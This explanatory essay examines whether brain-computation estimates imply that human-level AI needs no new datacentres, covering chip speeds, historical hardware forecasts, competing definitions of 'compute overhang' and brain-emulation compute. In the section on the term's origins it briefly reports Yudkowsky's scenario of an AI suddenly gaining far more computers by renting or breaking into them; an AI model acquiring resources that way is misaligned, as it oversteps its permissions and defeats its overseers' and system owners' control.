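# Compute overhang: do estimates of the brain's computation mean that human-level AI needs no new datacentres?

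## The argument and the terms it uses

A compute overhang is a surplus of computing hardware beyond what existing software can exploit. In artificial intelligence, the best-known version of the idea rests on comparing the human brain with a single chip. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second.

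Human-level AI here means AI that can perform the full range of cognitive tasks a human brain can, at comparable speed. If Carlsmith is right, one chip has the raw speed of one brain, and the world owns millions of such chips. The overhang argument is that human-level AI therefore needs only new software, not new datacentres, and that millions of copies could start work almost as soon as the software existed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did not draw that conclusion. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible, put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent, and warned that the software might be very hard to create.

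### Measuring computation

"Compute" means computing power, or the amount of computation done. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP measure a total, such as the computation used in a whole project. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure a rate, and are the unit for both chip speeds and estimates of the brain's computation.

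These numbers are written as powers of ten because they are too long to write out conveniently. The number 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and a person doing one sum per second would need about 32 million years to do that many. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000.

A chip's rate also depends on how precisely it stores each number. Computers store numbers in bits, which are digits that are either 0 or 1. Thirty-two bits hold about seven decimal digits, 16 bits hold roughly three, and 8 bits hold barely more than one. AI systems still work well at lower precision, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed, as NVIDIA (2022) explained when it introduced the H100. The table compares the H100 with Rubin, which NVIDIA had in full production by late 2026.

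| Precision | H100, FLOP/s | Rubin, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 16 bits | 1 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8 bits | 2 × 10^15 | 1.75 × 10^16 |

NVIDIA's product page lists a larger figure for the H100, almost 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, but this assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification sheet, the figure should be halved for ordinary work. Lower precision explains only part of the jump between the table's top two rows. Most of it comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add whole grids of numbers (matrices). Without them, the H100 reaches only about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's preliminary figures. The match between one chip and one brain therefore holds for matrix arithmetic at low precision. At 32 bits, the same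 chip provides about a fifteenth of 10^15 FLOP/s.

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple operations at the same time. NVIDIA's are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design first used for video games, while Google and Amazon use their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress describes a datacentre as tens of thousands of computers and their supporting infrastructure in a specially designed building. NVIDIA calculates that a site drawing 100 megawatts can hold about 40,000 Rubin chips. Together these would provide 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, the raw speed of 160,000 brains if 10^15 FLOP/s is the right figure for one brain. Some sites are far bigger. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas costs $32 billion and needs enough electricity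 to serve the population of Seattle.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites, and sends its own signals down a longer fibre, the axon. Its signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The far end of the axon splits into many branches, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals into the gap, which change the receiving neuron's voltage and make it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes the weights, which is one of the main ways a brain learns.

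*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the human brain about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. That is an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Most brain estimates count what happens at the synapses. Carlsmith counts each arrival of one spike at one synapse as a "spike through a synapse", and his main estimate multiplies the number of these events per second by the FLOP that each might take to model.

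Artificial neural networks, the basis of modern AI, use a much simplified version of this picture. An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, which is why so much of the area of AI chips is used for multiplying and adding. The resemblance makes FLOP/s a convenient common unit, but it does not show that the brain carries out anything like a FLOP, and Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates do not assume that it does.

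Engineers set a network's weights by training it. They feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want, adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this over a vast number of examples. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the system, which means passing new inputs through the trained network. Engineers also call this inference.

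Training a system takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One H100 at full speed would take more than 3,000 years to do that much computation. A brain estimate in FLOP/s covers only the speed a finished system might need, not the computation needed to produce one.

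### Hardware parity as a forecast

Comparisons between brains and computers are decades older than the H100, and were first used to predict when AI would arrive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, then plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 and extended the curve. Computer performance seemed by then to be doubling every 12 months. At that pace, home computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2030.

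The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of argument from a larger estimate of the brain's computation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He was relaxed about errors in the estimate, and for his purpose he was right to be. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only ten years. The overhang argument is more sensitive to such errors because it divides the computing power that exists at one moment by the brain estimate. If that estimate is 1,000 times too low, the calculated number of brain equivalents is 1,000 times too high.

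Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better than Kurzweil's. According to Carlsmith's figures, an NVIDIA V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. That matches Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, at ten times his target price but ten years before his target date. It is also equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, about 2,000 times less than Kurzweil forecast for 2023.

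The old objection to all such forecasts is that hardware does nothing without software. Both men knew this. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in an interview, *The Singularity*, he granted that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He answered that scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its methods. On that basis, he also predicted when the software would arrive. *Ray Kurzweil*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, reproduces his recollection that in 1999 he used the hardware trend to predict human-level machines by 2029.

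Moravec answered that from 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but funding for AI shrank and its researchers kept using machines that ran about one million instructions per second. He thought this explained most of the field's disappointments. After 1990, the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech soon followed.

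The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed was the limit there. Those researchers had picked problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, which faster chips would not necessarily help with. Moravec replied that other bottlenecks would come to the fore if someone dumped "100 Teraops" on a few researchers overnight, but that under the circumstances of 1998 computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". One hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second. A single H100 does ten times as many, so the case that Moravec set aside as extreme is now ordinary, and by his reasoning hardware is no longer the obvious thing to watch.

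Others had already claimed that the hardware was sufficient. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) is a note by the computer scientist John McCarthy on an earlier paper of Moravec's. McCarthy doubted that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but he thought that the computers of 1976 could reach it if "well enough programmed". AI laboratories then used machines that ran about a million instructions per second, so McCarthy in effect put the brain's computation a billion times lower than Carlsmith did. In the 1998 commentary, a systems architect, Dan Clemmensen, guessed that a desktop computer with less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could equal Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten the world chess champion, even on problems other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI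 already existed and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming". Moravec had estimated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the power of a brain.

Nobody has refuted McCarthy or Clemmensen, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a program that turns a 1976 computer into a human-level mind may exist in principle even if nobody ever finds it. Every claim that some amount of hardware is "enough" has this weakness.

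### The argument in steps

The modern argument replaces the forecast of a date with a claim about the present. It has five premises and two conclusions.

1. Some rate of computation, F, is enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, given the right program.
2. Existing AI chips together supply many times F.
3. Those chips could actually use their speed on such a program.
4. People can create the program with hardware that already exists.

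*Therefore human-level AI needs no new datacentres.*

5. Once the program exists, many copies of it can run at once.

*Therefore AI capability would jump when the program arrives.*

People disagree most about premise 4 and the last step, from many copies to a jump. Premises 1 and 2 have to be judged together, because it is easy to accept that some F is enough if F may be as large as one likes. The argument works only if the same value of F is high enough for the brain and low enough for the world's chips to supply many times over. By late 2025 chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents (a unit equal to the computing power of one H100), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That is enough for about 15 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only about 15 at 10^21 FLOP/s, a level that Carlsmith thought unlikely but did not exclude.

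Premise 3 is a claim about engineering. A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrives in time, which depends on memory and the connections between chips. Carlsmith's estimates don't support the premise, because he assumed for simplicity that both are adequate and warned readers not to conclude from the estimates that any particular computer could match a brain.

The old software objection now applies to premise 4. Today's developers mostly obtain software by training, so the premise depends on whether a training run that fits on existing chips could produce a human-level system, and on how many failed experiments would come first. Moravec and Hanson were already arguing about this in 1998. Moravec sketched a case in which ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each had enough computing power for human-level AI six years sooner than a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations.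 He doubted that the ten would succeed, because so few people could not get through enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the sketch needed a formula for how machines and researchers combine to produce discoveries, which estimates of the brain's speed do not provide.

Premise 5 has the simplest support. Kurzweil noted that a person who learns French cannot transfer that knowledge directly to someone else, whereas a computer can pass on what it has learned as a file. Moravec expected large machines "at the factory" to do the training and many smaller ones to run the results. The step from copying to a jump in capability is less secure, because it assumes that a million copies can achieve far more than a few, and that the chips are not already running systems almost as good.

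The second conclusion could also hold without the first. If training a human-level system requires new datacentres, premise 4 is false and the first conclusion loses its support. But the new chips could run copies of the system once training ended, so there would be more copies than existing chips alone could run, and the case for a jump might be stronger.

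## What "compute overhang" means

Writers on AI have used "compute overhang", "computing overhang" and "hardware overhang" to mean several things. One is that chips are plentiful for running an AI system but scarce for training one, and another is the reverse. Evidence for one kind of surplus is often not evidence for another, so it matters which one a writer means.

### Where the term comes from

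LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, cites a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was already using the term "hardware overhang" four years earlier, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He first described an AI that suddenly gets hold of far more computers by renting them or breaking into them. He then added a "subtler sort" of overhang, in speed. Processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles per second, 20 million times the rate of a neuron, which fires perhaps 100 times per second. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain. If so, a comparison in FLOP/s leaves out part of the surplus.

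Two years later, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out when to expect an overhang. They started with forecasts like Moravec's. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) wrote that such forecasts assume cheap hardware at the level of the brain would lead to the software within about two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) reported that the evidence for this link was weak in many fields, and asked what would follow if software were the bottleneck. Hardware would then keep improving after it had passed the level of the brain. When the missing ideas came, their discoverers could run many copies of the new AI, or bigger and faster versions. If hardware were the bottleneck, the first human-level AI would need about the largest computer its makers could afford, leaving little computing power for copies.

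On this account, an overhang arises when the software for human-level AI arrives later than the hardware needed to run it. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that the software arrives 15 years after a computer equal to the brain has become affordable. After those ten doublings, the same budget would pay for about 1,000 copies, instead of the one it would have paid for with no delay.

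Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, briefly described the same scenario for general readers. In it, computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult", and once somebody finds them, AIs could soon outnumber people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also used "hardware overhang" in this sense in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the idea widely known. He extended the word to other unused resources. A "content overhang" is material, such as the text of the internet, that a system could absorb once it could understand it. An "algorithm overhang" is a set of improvements that people have designed in advance.

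Bostrom thought a hardware overhang was likely, but he wasn't certain because the first human-level system might need a supercomputer too expensive to duplicate. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group discussion of the book, objected that if extra hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, developers should already have been using a lot of it before they reached human level. For the kind of overhang Bostrom described, something must therefore have made the spare chips of little use until the last piece of software was in place.

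### Three ratios

Current definitions of "compute overhang" compare different pairs of quantities, and writing each one as a ratio is the clearest way to tell them apart.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) keeps to Bostrom's sense. AI Impacts, a research project on forecasting AI, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. This is an overhang in running, and its size is the number of copies that the hardware could support:

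*copies = computing power available ÷ running compute of one copy*

The available computing power is at most the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips in existence. It may be much less, because AI Impacts counts only hardware that people can divert to the new system, and the owners of busy chips may not want to give them up. AI Impacts sets no threshold for "many". It also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap, and the first powerful systems are expensive and therefore rare.

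The LessWrong wiki has a broader definition: new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. What counts here is a gain in efficiency:

*gain = compute the old algorithm needs ÷ compute the new algorithm needs for the same result*

The wiki's example comes from production planning, not human-level AI. According to a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president, computers solved a benchmark problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A 1988 computer running the algorithms of 2003 could therefore have solved the problem about 43,000 times faster.

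By this definition, any large algorithmic advance reveals an overhang, and usually nobody can measure it until the better algorithm exists. Researchers who study AI progress use a more neutral term, "effective compute", for much the same thing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as the compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A tenfold gain lets a laboratory do with its current chips what would otherwise take ten times as many. For human-level AI, the LessWrong entry adds that the new system must need only a small fraction of the easily available hardware, which makes its definition close to AI Impacts'.

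A third definition comes from *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post that recommends avoiding the term. If people must have a standard meaning, the post would measure the overhang by how much bigger developers could soon make their largest training runs. This is an overhang in training:

*room to grow = largest run that someone could soon carry out ÷ largest run so far*

The definition of this ratio doesn't involve a human-level system, so the ratio can be large when nobody knows how to build one. It can also fall to 1 when there are already enough chips to run millions of copies of such a system.

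### Before and after human-level AI

One commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* objected that the proposed definition had little to do with Bostrom's subject, which was how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. They suggested splitting the term in two, using the abbreviation AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is roughly what human-level AI means here.

There is a "pre-AGI" overhang to the degree that researchers could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before they have scaled up their training runs as far as they quickly could. This could already be true in two ways. Present methods, with some obvious adjustments, might be enough if someone spent more on them, though still less than a Manhattan Project would cost. Or present methods might fail at any scale, but researchers might have a realistic chance of discovering the insights that would make a training run of feasible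 size succeed.

A "post-AGI" overhang is the room for improvement that remains once the first AGI exists. The commenter first described it as the gap between the compute used to build that system and the more efficient designs that AI could soon help to find. After another reader asked what the compute was being compared with, the commenter corrected the definition to the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design trained with the same amount of compute.

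The revised version is harder to use because intelligence has no agreed unit. One way around this is to use effective compute, which measures how much more compute the old design would have needed to match the new one. The post-AGI overhang is then LessWrong's efficiency ratio, measured from the day the first human-level system appears. This is also the quantity that matters for whether AI systems could improve AI software without new chips, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) investigates.

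### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a breakthrough produces a human-level system that runs on one H100. In the second, a single copy of a human-level system needs every AI chip on Earth. In the third, a company could afford a training run 100 times larger than any so far but has not tried one. In the fourth, governments halt all large training runs while chip factories keep working.

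| Case | Overhang in running (AI Impacts) | Gain in efficiency (LessWrong) | Overhang in training (*Taboo "compute overhang"*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough runs on one chip | Yes | Yes | Depends on the size of its training run |
| One copy needs every chip | No | Possibly | No |
| Run 100 times larger is affordable | Unknown | No | Yes, if the chips are available |
| Training stops, factories do not | Only if the software arrives later | Not from the halt itself | Yes, once the halt ends |

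When most people hear the term, they picture the breakthrough on one chip. In that case, the chips delivered by late 2025 could run about 15 million copies of the system. There may also be an overhang in training, depending on how many chips the developers used to train the system. If they used a few hundred, somebody could repeat the process at a vastly larger scale within weeks. But if the training took every chip they could get, nobody could attempt anything bigger soon, however many copies were running.

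AI Impacts contrasts an overhang with a system that needs every chip, so that there is only one, very expensive copy. The system's algorithm may still be a great advance. If older methods would have needed 1,000 times the world's chips, the new one meets the first sentence of LessWrong's definition but not the later condition about using a small fraction of the hardware. There could also be a large post-AGI overhang. If the system or its makers found a design that needed only a thousandth of the compute, the same chips would run 1,000 copies, creating an overhang in running without any new chips.

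The company with money to spare has, in principle, a training overhang of a factor of 100. A run 100 times larger than the biggest of 2025 would take roughly 10^28 FLOP and occupy about 1.2 million H100s for 100 days, even if every chip worked at full speed. That is about 8 per cent of the stock delivered by late 2025, but other people are using most of those chips, so the company's money helps only if it can buy or rent enough of them soon. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported in April 2026 that leading laboratories feared they had spent too little on compute, in some cases because they had failed to secure enough energy, chips or datacentre leases. Such a company may be able to pay for a much larger run and still be unable to start it. Whether the company also has an overhang in running is unclear, because nobody knows what the larger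 training run would produce or how much compute the resulting system would need.

During the halt, the largest run so far stays the same size while hardware for the next one accumulates. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the largest possible run would be eight times bigger after three years. People arguing about pausing AI development usually mean this kind of overhang. The chips would also add to an overhang in running, but only if human-level software arrived afterwards. *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that the more hardware has progressed by the time machine intelligence arrives, the larger the overhang. The halt does not itself improve efficiency, although researchers might keep looking for better algorithms in small experiments.

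### What a brain estimate can measure

The number of copies in the first ratio depends on the compute needed to run a system that does not exist yet. A brain estimate can stand in for that figure because it is in FLOP/s, the same unit as chip speed. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain, at no greater cost than running a brain. It reasons that such hardware would give human-level AI if the software were at least as good as the brain's. AI Impacts put the chance that such hardware already existed at 30 per cent, and the chance that it would arrive later but by 2040 at a further 45 per cent, but said it was not confident in these figures.

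Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, and the first human-level program may be much less efficient than the best one. If it needs 100 times as much compute as the brain estimate, the world can run a hundredth as many copies. It could also need less compute than the estimate. According to LessWrong, the brain's algorithms are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI, since they did not evolve to run on computers.

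Calculating the training overhang requires the size of the largest training run so far and the chips and money available for the next one, but no estimate of the brain's computation. A brain estimate matters only for the further question of whether the larger run would produce a human-level system. It gives a rough idea of how much computation such a system would do per second of operation, and a system that does more computation generally takes more computation to train on each example. But the estimate doesn't determine how many examples the system would need. Two systems that do the same amount of computation per second can differ a thousandfold in training compute if one needs 1,000 times as many examples.

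### Whether to keep the term

*Taboo "compute overhang"* rightly objects to the term, which researchers had defined in several different ways. Friends whom the writer asked also gave different answers. One commenter listed seven things they used the phrase for, including the chance of a breakthrough by "a couple hackers in a garage", the likelihood that researchers had missed easy improvements, and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and to run it. The term is still in use, for example in the title of Newman's 2026 essay on the current state of AI, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

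The post also allows a milder remedy, defining the term at each use, and a commenter agreed with that. A definition is enough to make a single claim clear, but it tends to drop out when other people repeat the claim. If a writer says there is an overhang, meaning that a company could enlarge its training runs, a reader who doesn't see the definition may conclude that millions of human-level systems could start work tomorrow. The third test case shows why that does not follow. Saying "overhang in running" or "overhang in training" prevents the mistake, adds only two words, and keeps a short name for two situations that are otherwise tedious to describe.

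The most common definition among the friends, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, should be dropped. The post calls it "not a useful concept". When a commenter asked why, the reply was that with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only for a given level of algorithmic progress. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this trade-off with hypothetical curves for the board game Go, on which many combinations of hardware and software give the same strength of play. Another commenter suggested asking instead how likely it is that a few easily found insights would allow people to build AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs to date.

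The claim that human-level AI needs no new datacentres is very close to the meaning of "compute overhang" that the post rejects. Both need the condition in premise 4, that people can create the program with the hardware they have. Without that condition, McCarthy's computers of 1976 would count as an overhang too.

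## What a brain estimate in FLOP/s claims

People who say that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s may mean that this much computation is enough to do what the brain does, given the right program. They may instead mean that this is the minimum any program would need, or that the brain "equals" a computer of that speed, as if it had a rated performance like a chip's. The overhang argument rests on the first claim, which is also the easiest of the three to support with evidence.

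### Enough, least and equivalent

The rate F in premise 1 of the overhang argument has to be high enough for every cognitive task a human brain can perform. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading about a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Without the deadlines, a slow computer could eventually finish any of these tasks. The definition leaves out consciousness and personal identity. It also doesn't require one system to match the best human at everything at once, so F is the rate for one person, not a team of experts.

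Carlsmith uses the example of a bridge to separate "enough" from "least". Someone wonders whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. Only one such bridge exists, so they look at it for evidence. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. The minimum might be lower, but the count doesn't show by how much, because nobody has worked out which design uses the fewest bricks. If the existing bridge is steel, they can still try to calculate how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. But they can't say how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" until somebody explains what the number is for.

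The minimum FLOP/s may be well below what a computer would need to run the brain's own methods. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a limited genome and use slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could not start again from scratch. Engineers face few of these limits. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. Because F has to cover every task, a few such tasks would be enough to keep the minimum high. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

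An "enough" figure is therefore an upper bound on the minimum FLOP/s needed. If we divide the total FLOP/s of the world's chips by this figure, the chips could run at least that many copies of a human-level AI with the most efficient possible program. The first such program that people write may need more FLOP/s, so the chips may run fewer copies of it.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Claims that the brain "equals" some number of FLOP/s are common. AI Impacts (2015), for example, compared communication in brains and computers and concluded that a brain "would perform" roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s if both had the same ratio of communication to calculation. It said it had not investigated how similar the ratios were. Even if they were identical, it would be unclear what it means for a brain to "perform" FLOP. Carlsmith found no agreed meaning and sorted the possibilities into four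 groups. One way to test them is to apply each to a chip whose capacity is known. NVIDIA's V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so a good definition of a machine's capacity in FLOP/s should give about that number for it.

**Task performance alone.** On this reading, the brain's equivalent is the least FLOP/s that would match its performance, by any method. The definition is simple, but it depends on how efficient algorithms can be, which studying the brain does not reveal. It also fails the test with the chip, because if a V100 is running a wasteful program, a better one could do the same task with far fewer than 10^14 FLOP/s.

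**Task performance in a brain-like way.** Requiring the program to resemble the brain makes neuroscience more relevant, but someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. It is hard to say whether a program would count if it divided its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but did everything within each half in a completely different way. The same difficulty arises with computers that people understand perfectly. For example, a program that plays the video game Donkey Kong "the way the 6502 does it", referring to a simple processor from the 1970s, might have to copy the processor's individual transistors, the circuits built from them or only the overall design.

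Carlsmith nevertheless gave rough probabilities for one brain-like design with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed for this design | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

These figures give a 45 per cent chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for such a model, slightly less than Carlsmith's "more likely than not" for a program of any kind. The chance for a program of any kind should be at least as high, because the most efficient program never needs more FLOP/s than the most efficient brain-like one.

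**Task performance by a system that people could find.** This reading counts only systems that some stated process could produce, such as training of the kind used today or a search that resembles evolution. Carlsmith prefers the version that estimates the FLOP/s the first human-built systems will use, because it bears most directly on when AI will match people. The overhang argument also depends on this number, because the millions of copies would be copies of a system that somebody had managed to build. But the number depends on how the search for software goes, which is hard to predict from measurements of the brain.

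**Analogies with engineered computers.** The number of operations a brain performs per second depends on what counts as an operation, and the word has no fixed meaning. Channels in the membranes of neurons open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, and anyone who counts one and not the other has to justify the choice. Carlsmith finds it more promising to ask how many FLOP/s it would take to match anything useful that a perfectly skilled programmer could make the machine do. For a V100, this correctly gives 10^14 FLOP/s, because no programmer can get more out of the chip. Applying the test to a brain would require deciding what counts as programming. Teaching is limited by the brain's own ways of learning, while unlimited rewiring would turn it into a different device.

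### Matching tasks and copying the biology

The most demanding kind of brain-likeness is emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. In their terms, a simulation reproduces only a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

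*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary to illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Human-level AI needs only the general abilities of a human brain, not a particular person's memories or the brain's internal workings.

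How much computation a brain emulation needs depends on how much detail it can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that it can leave out detail below a given scale if there is "scale separation", meaning that smaller-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. A computer's logic, for instance, can be modelled without its electric currents, but turbulence in a fluid can't be simplified this way. Nobody knows at which scale, if any, the brain can be. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the computation needed at several levels of detail, multiplying the number of parts by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. The last column below converts their figures into H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

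| What the model represents | FLOP/s | H100s for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical state of small compartments within neurons | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

These figures are very rough. For spiking neurons, the inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s rather than the stated 10^18, as Carlsmith pointed out. The disagreement is much larger at the molecular level. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, less than a ten-trillionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure.

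In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought that emulation would require a level of detail between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The chips delivered by late 2025 could run about 15,000 emulations at the bottom of that range, but less than a hundredth of one at the top. Carlsmith warned that the participants in such a workshop were unlikely to be representative. The poll was also about emulation, so it doesn't show that human-level AI needs that much computation.

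The levels also differ in how much modellers would have to understand about the brain. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a detailed model needs less insight into how the brain works as a whole, because its behaviour follows from the parts, but it needs far more computation. A model of groups of neurons needs less computation, but its builders must know what each group contributes. Kurzweil answers the software objection by saying that scientists could scan the brain and copy its methods. But if they rely more on copying and less on understanding, they would need a more detailed model, and there is less reason to assume that 10^15 FLOP/s will be enough.

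Larger simulations have not settled which level of detail is right. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model approaching the scale of the human brain that used simplified spiking neurons and ran on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. If speed increased in proportion to the number of chips, running it in real time would take roughly 0.9 to 1.7 million of the same GPUs. This figure doesn't measure the FLOP/s required, because memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. The work also did not establish that the model's level of detail was enough for human tasks. After the team tuned the model to brain scans, its activity matched them fairly well across the cortex (a correlation of 0.75), but many different models could produce similar scans.

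The report says that running biophysically detailed models in real time at full human scale would need "exascale" computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10^22 FLOP/s for a model of neurons' electrical compartments, so the two estimates may be for models with different amounts of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues say that how much detail a model needs is an open question that only experiments can answer. They recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, for which researchers can collect much more complete data. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring has been known since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Newer models reproduce some specific behaviours. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*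 puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

### Counting the parts of a computer

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, like most brain estimates, come from counting parts and allowing some number of operations for each. Carlsmith shows how badly this can go wrong by trying it on a V100, whose speed is known. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

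*2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s*

The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high and would imply that matching one V100 takes 200,000 V100s.

The count is too high because each transistor does only a tiny part of a calculation. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers needs more than 20,000 transistors, and many others on the chip store or move data. Someone who only needs the product can multiply the numbers directly, without reproducing all this switching. Estimates based on synapses will be too high for the same reason if large numbers of synapses together do something that takes only a little arithmetic.

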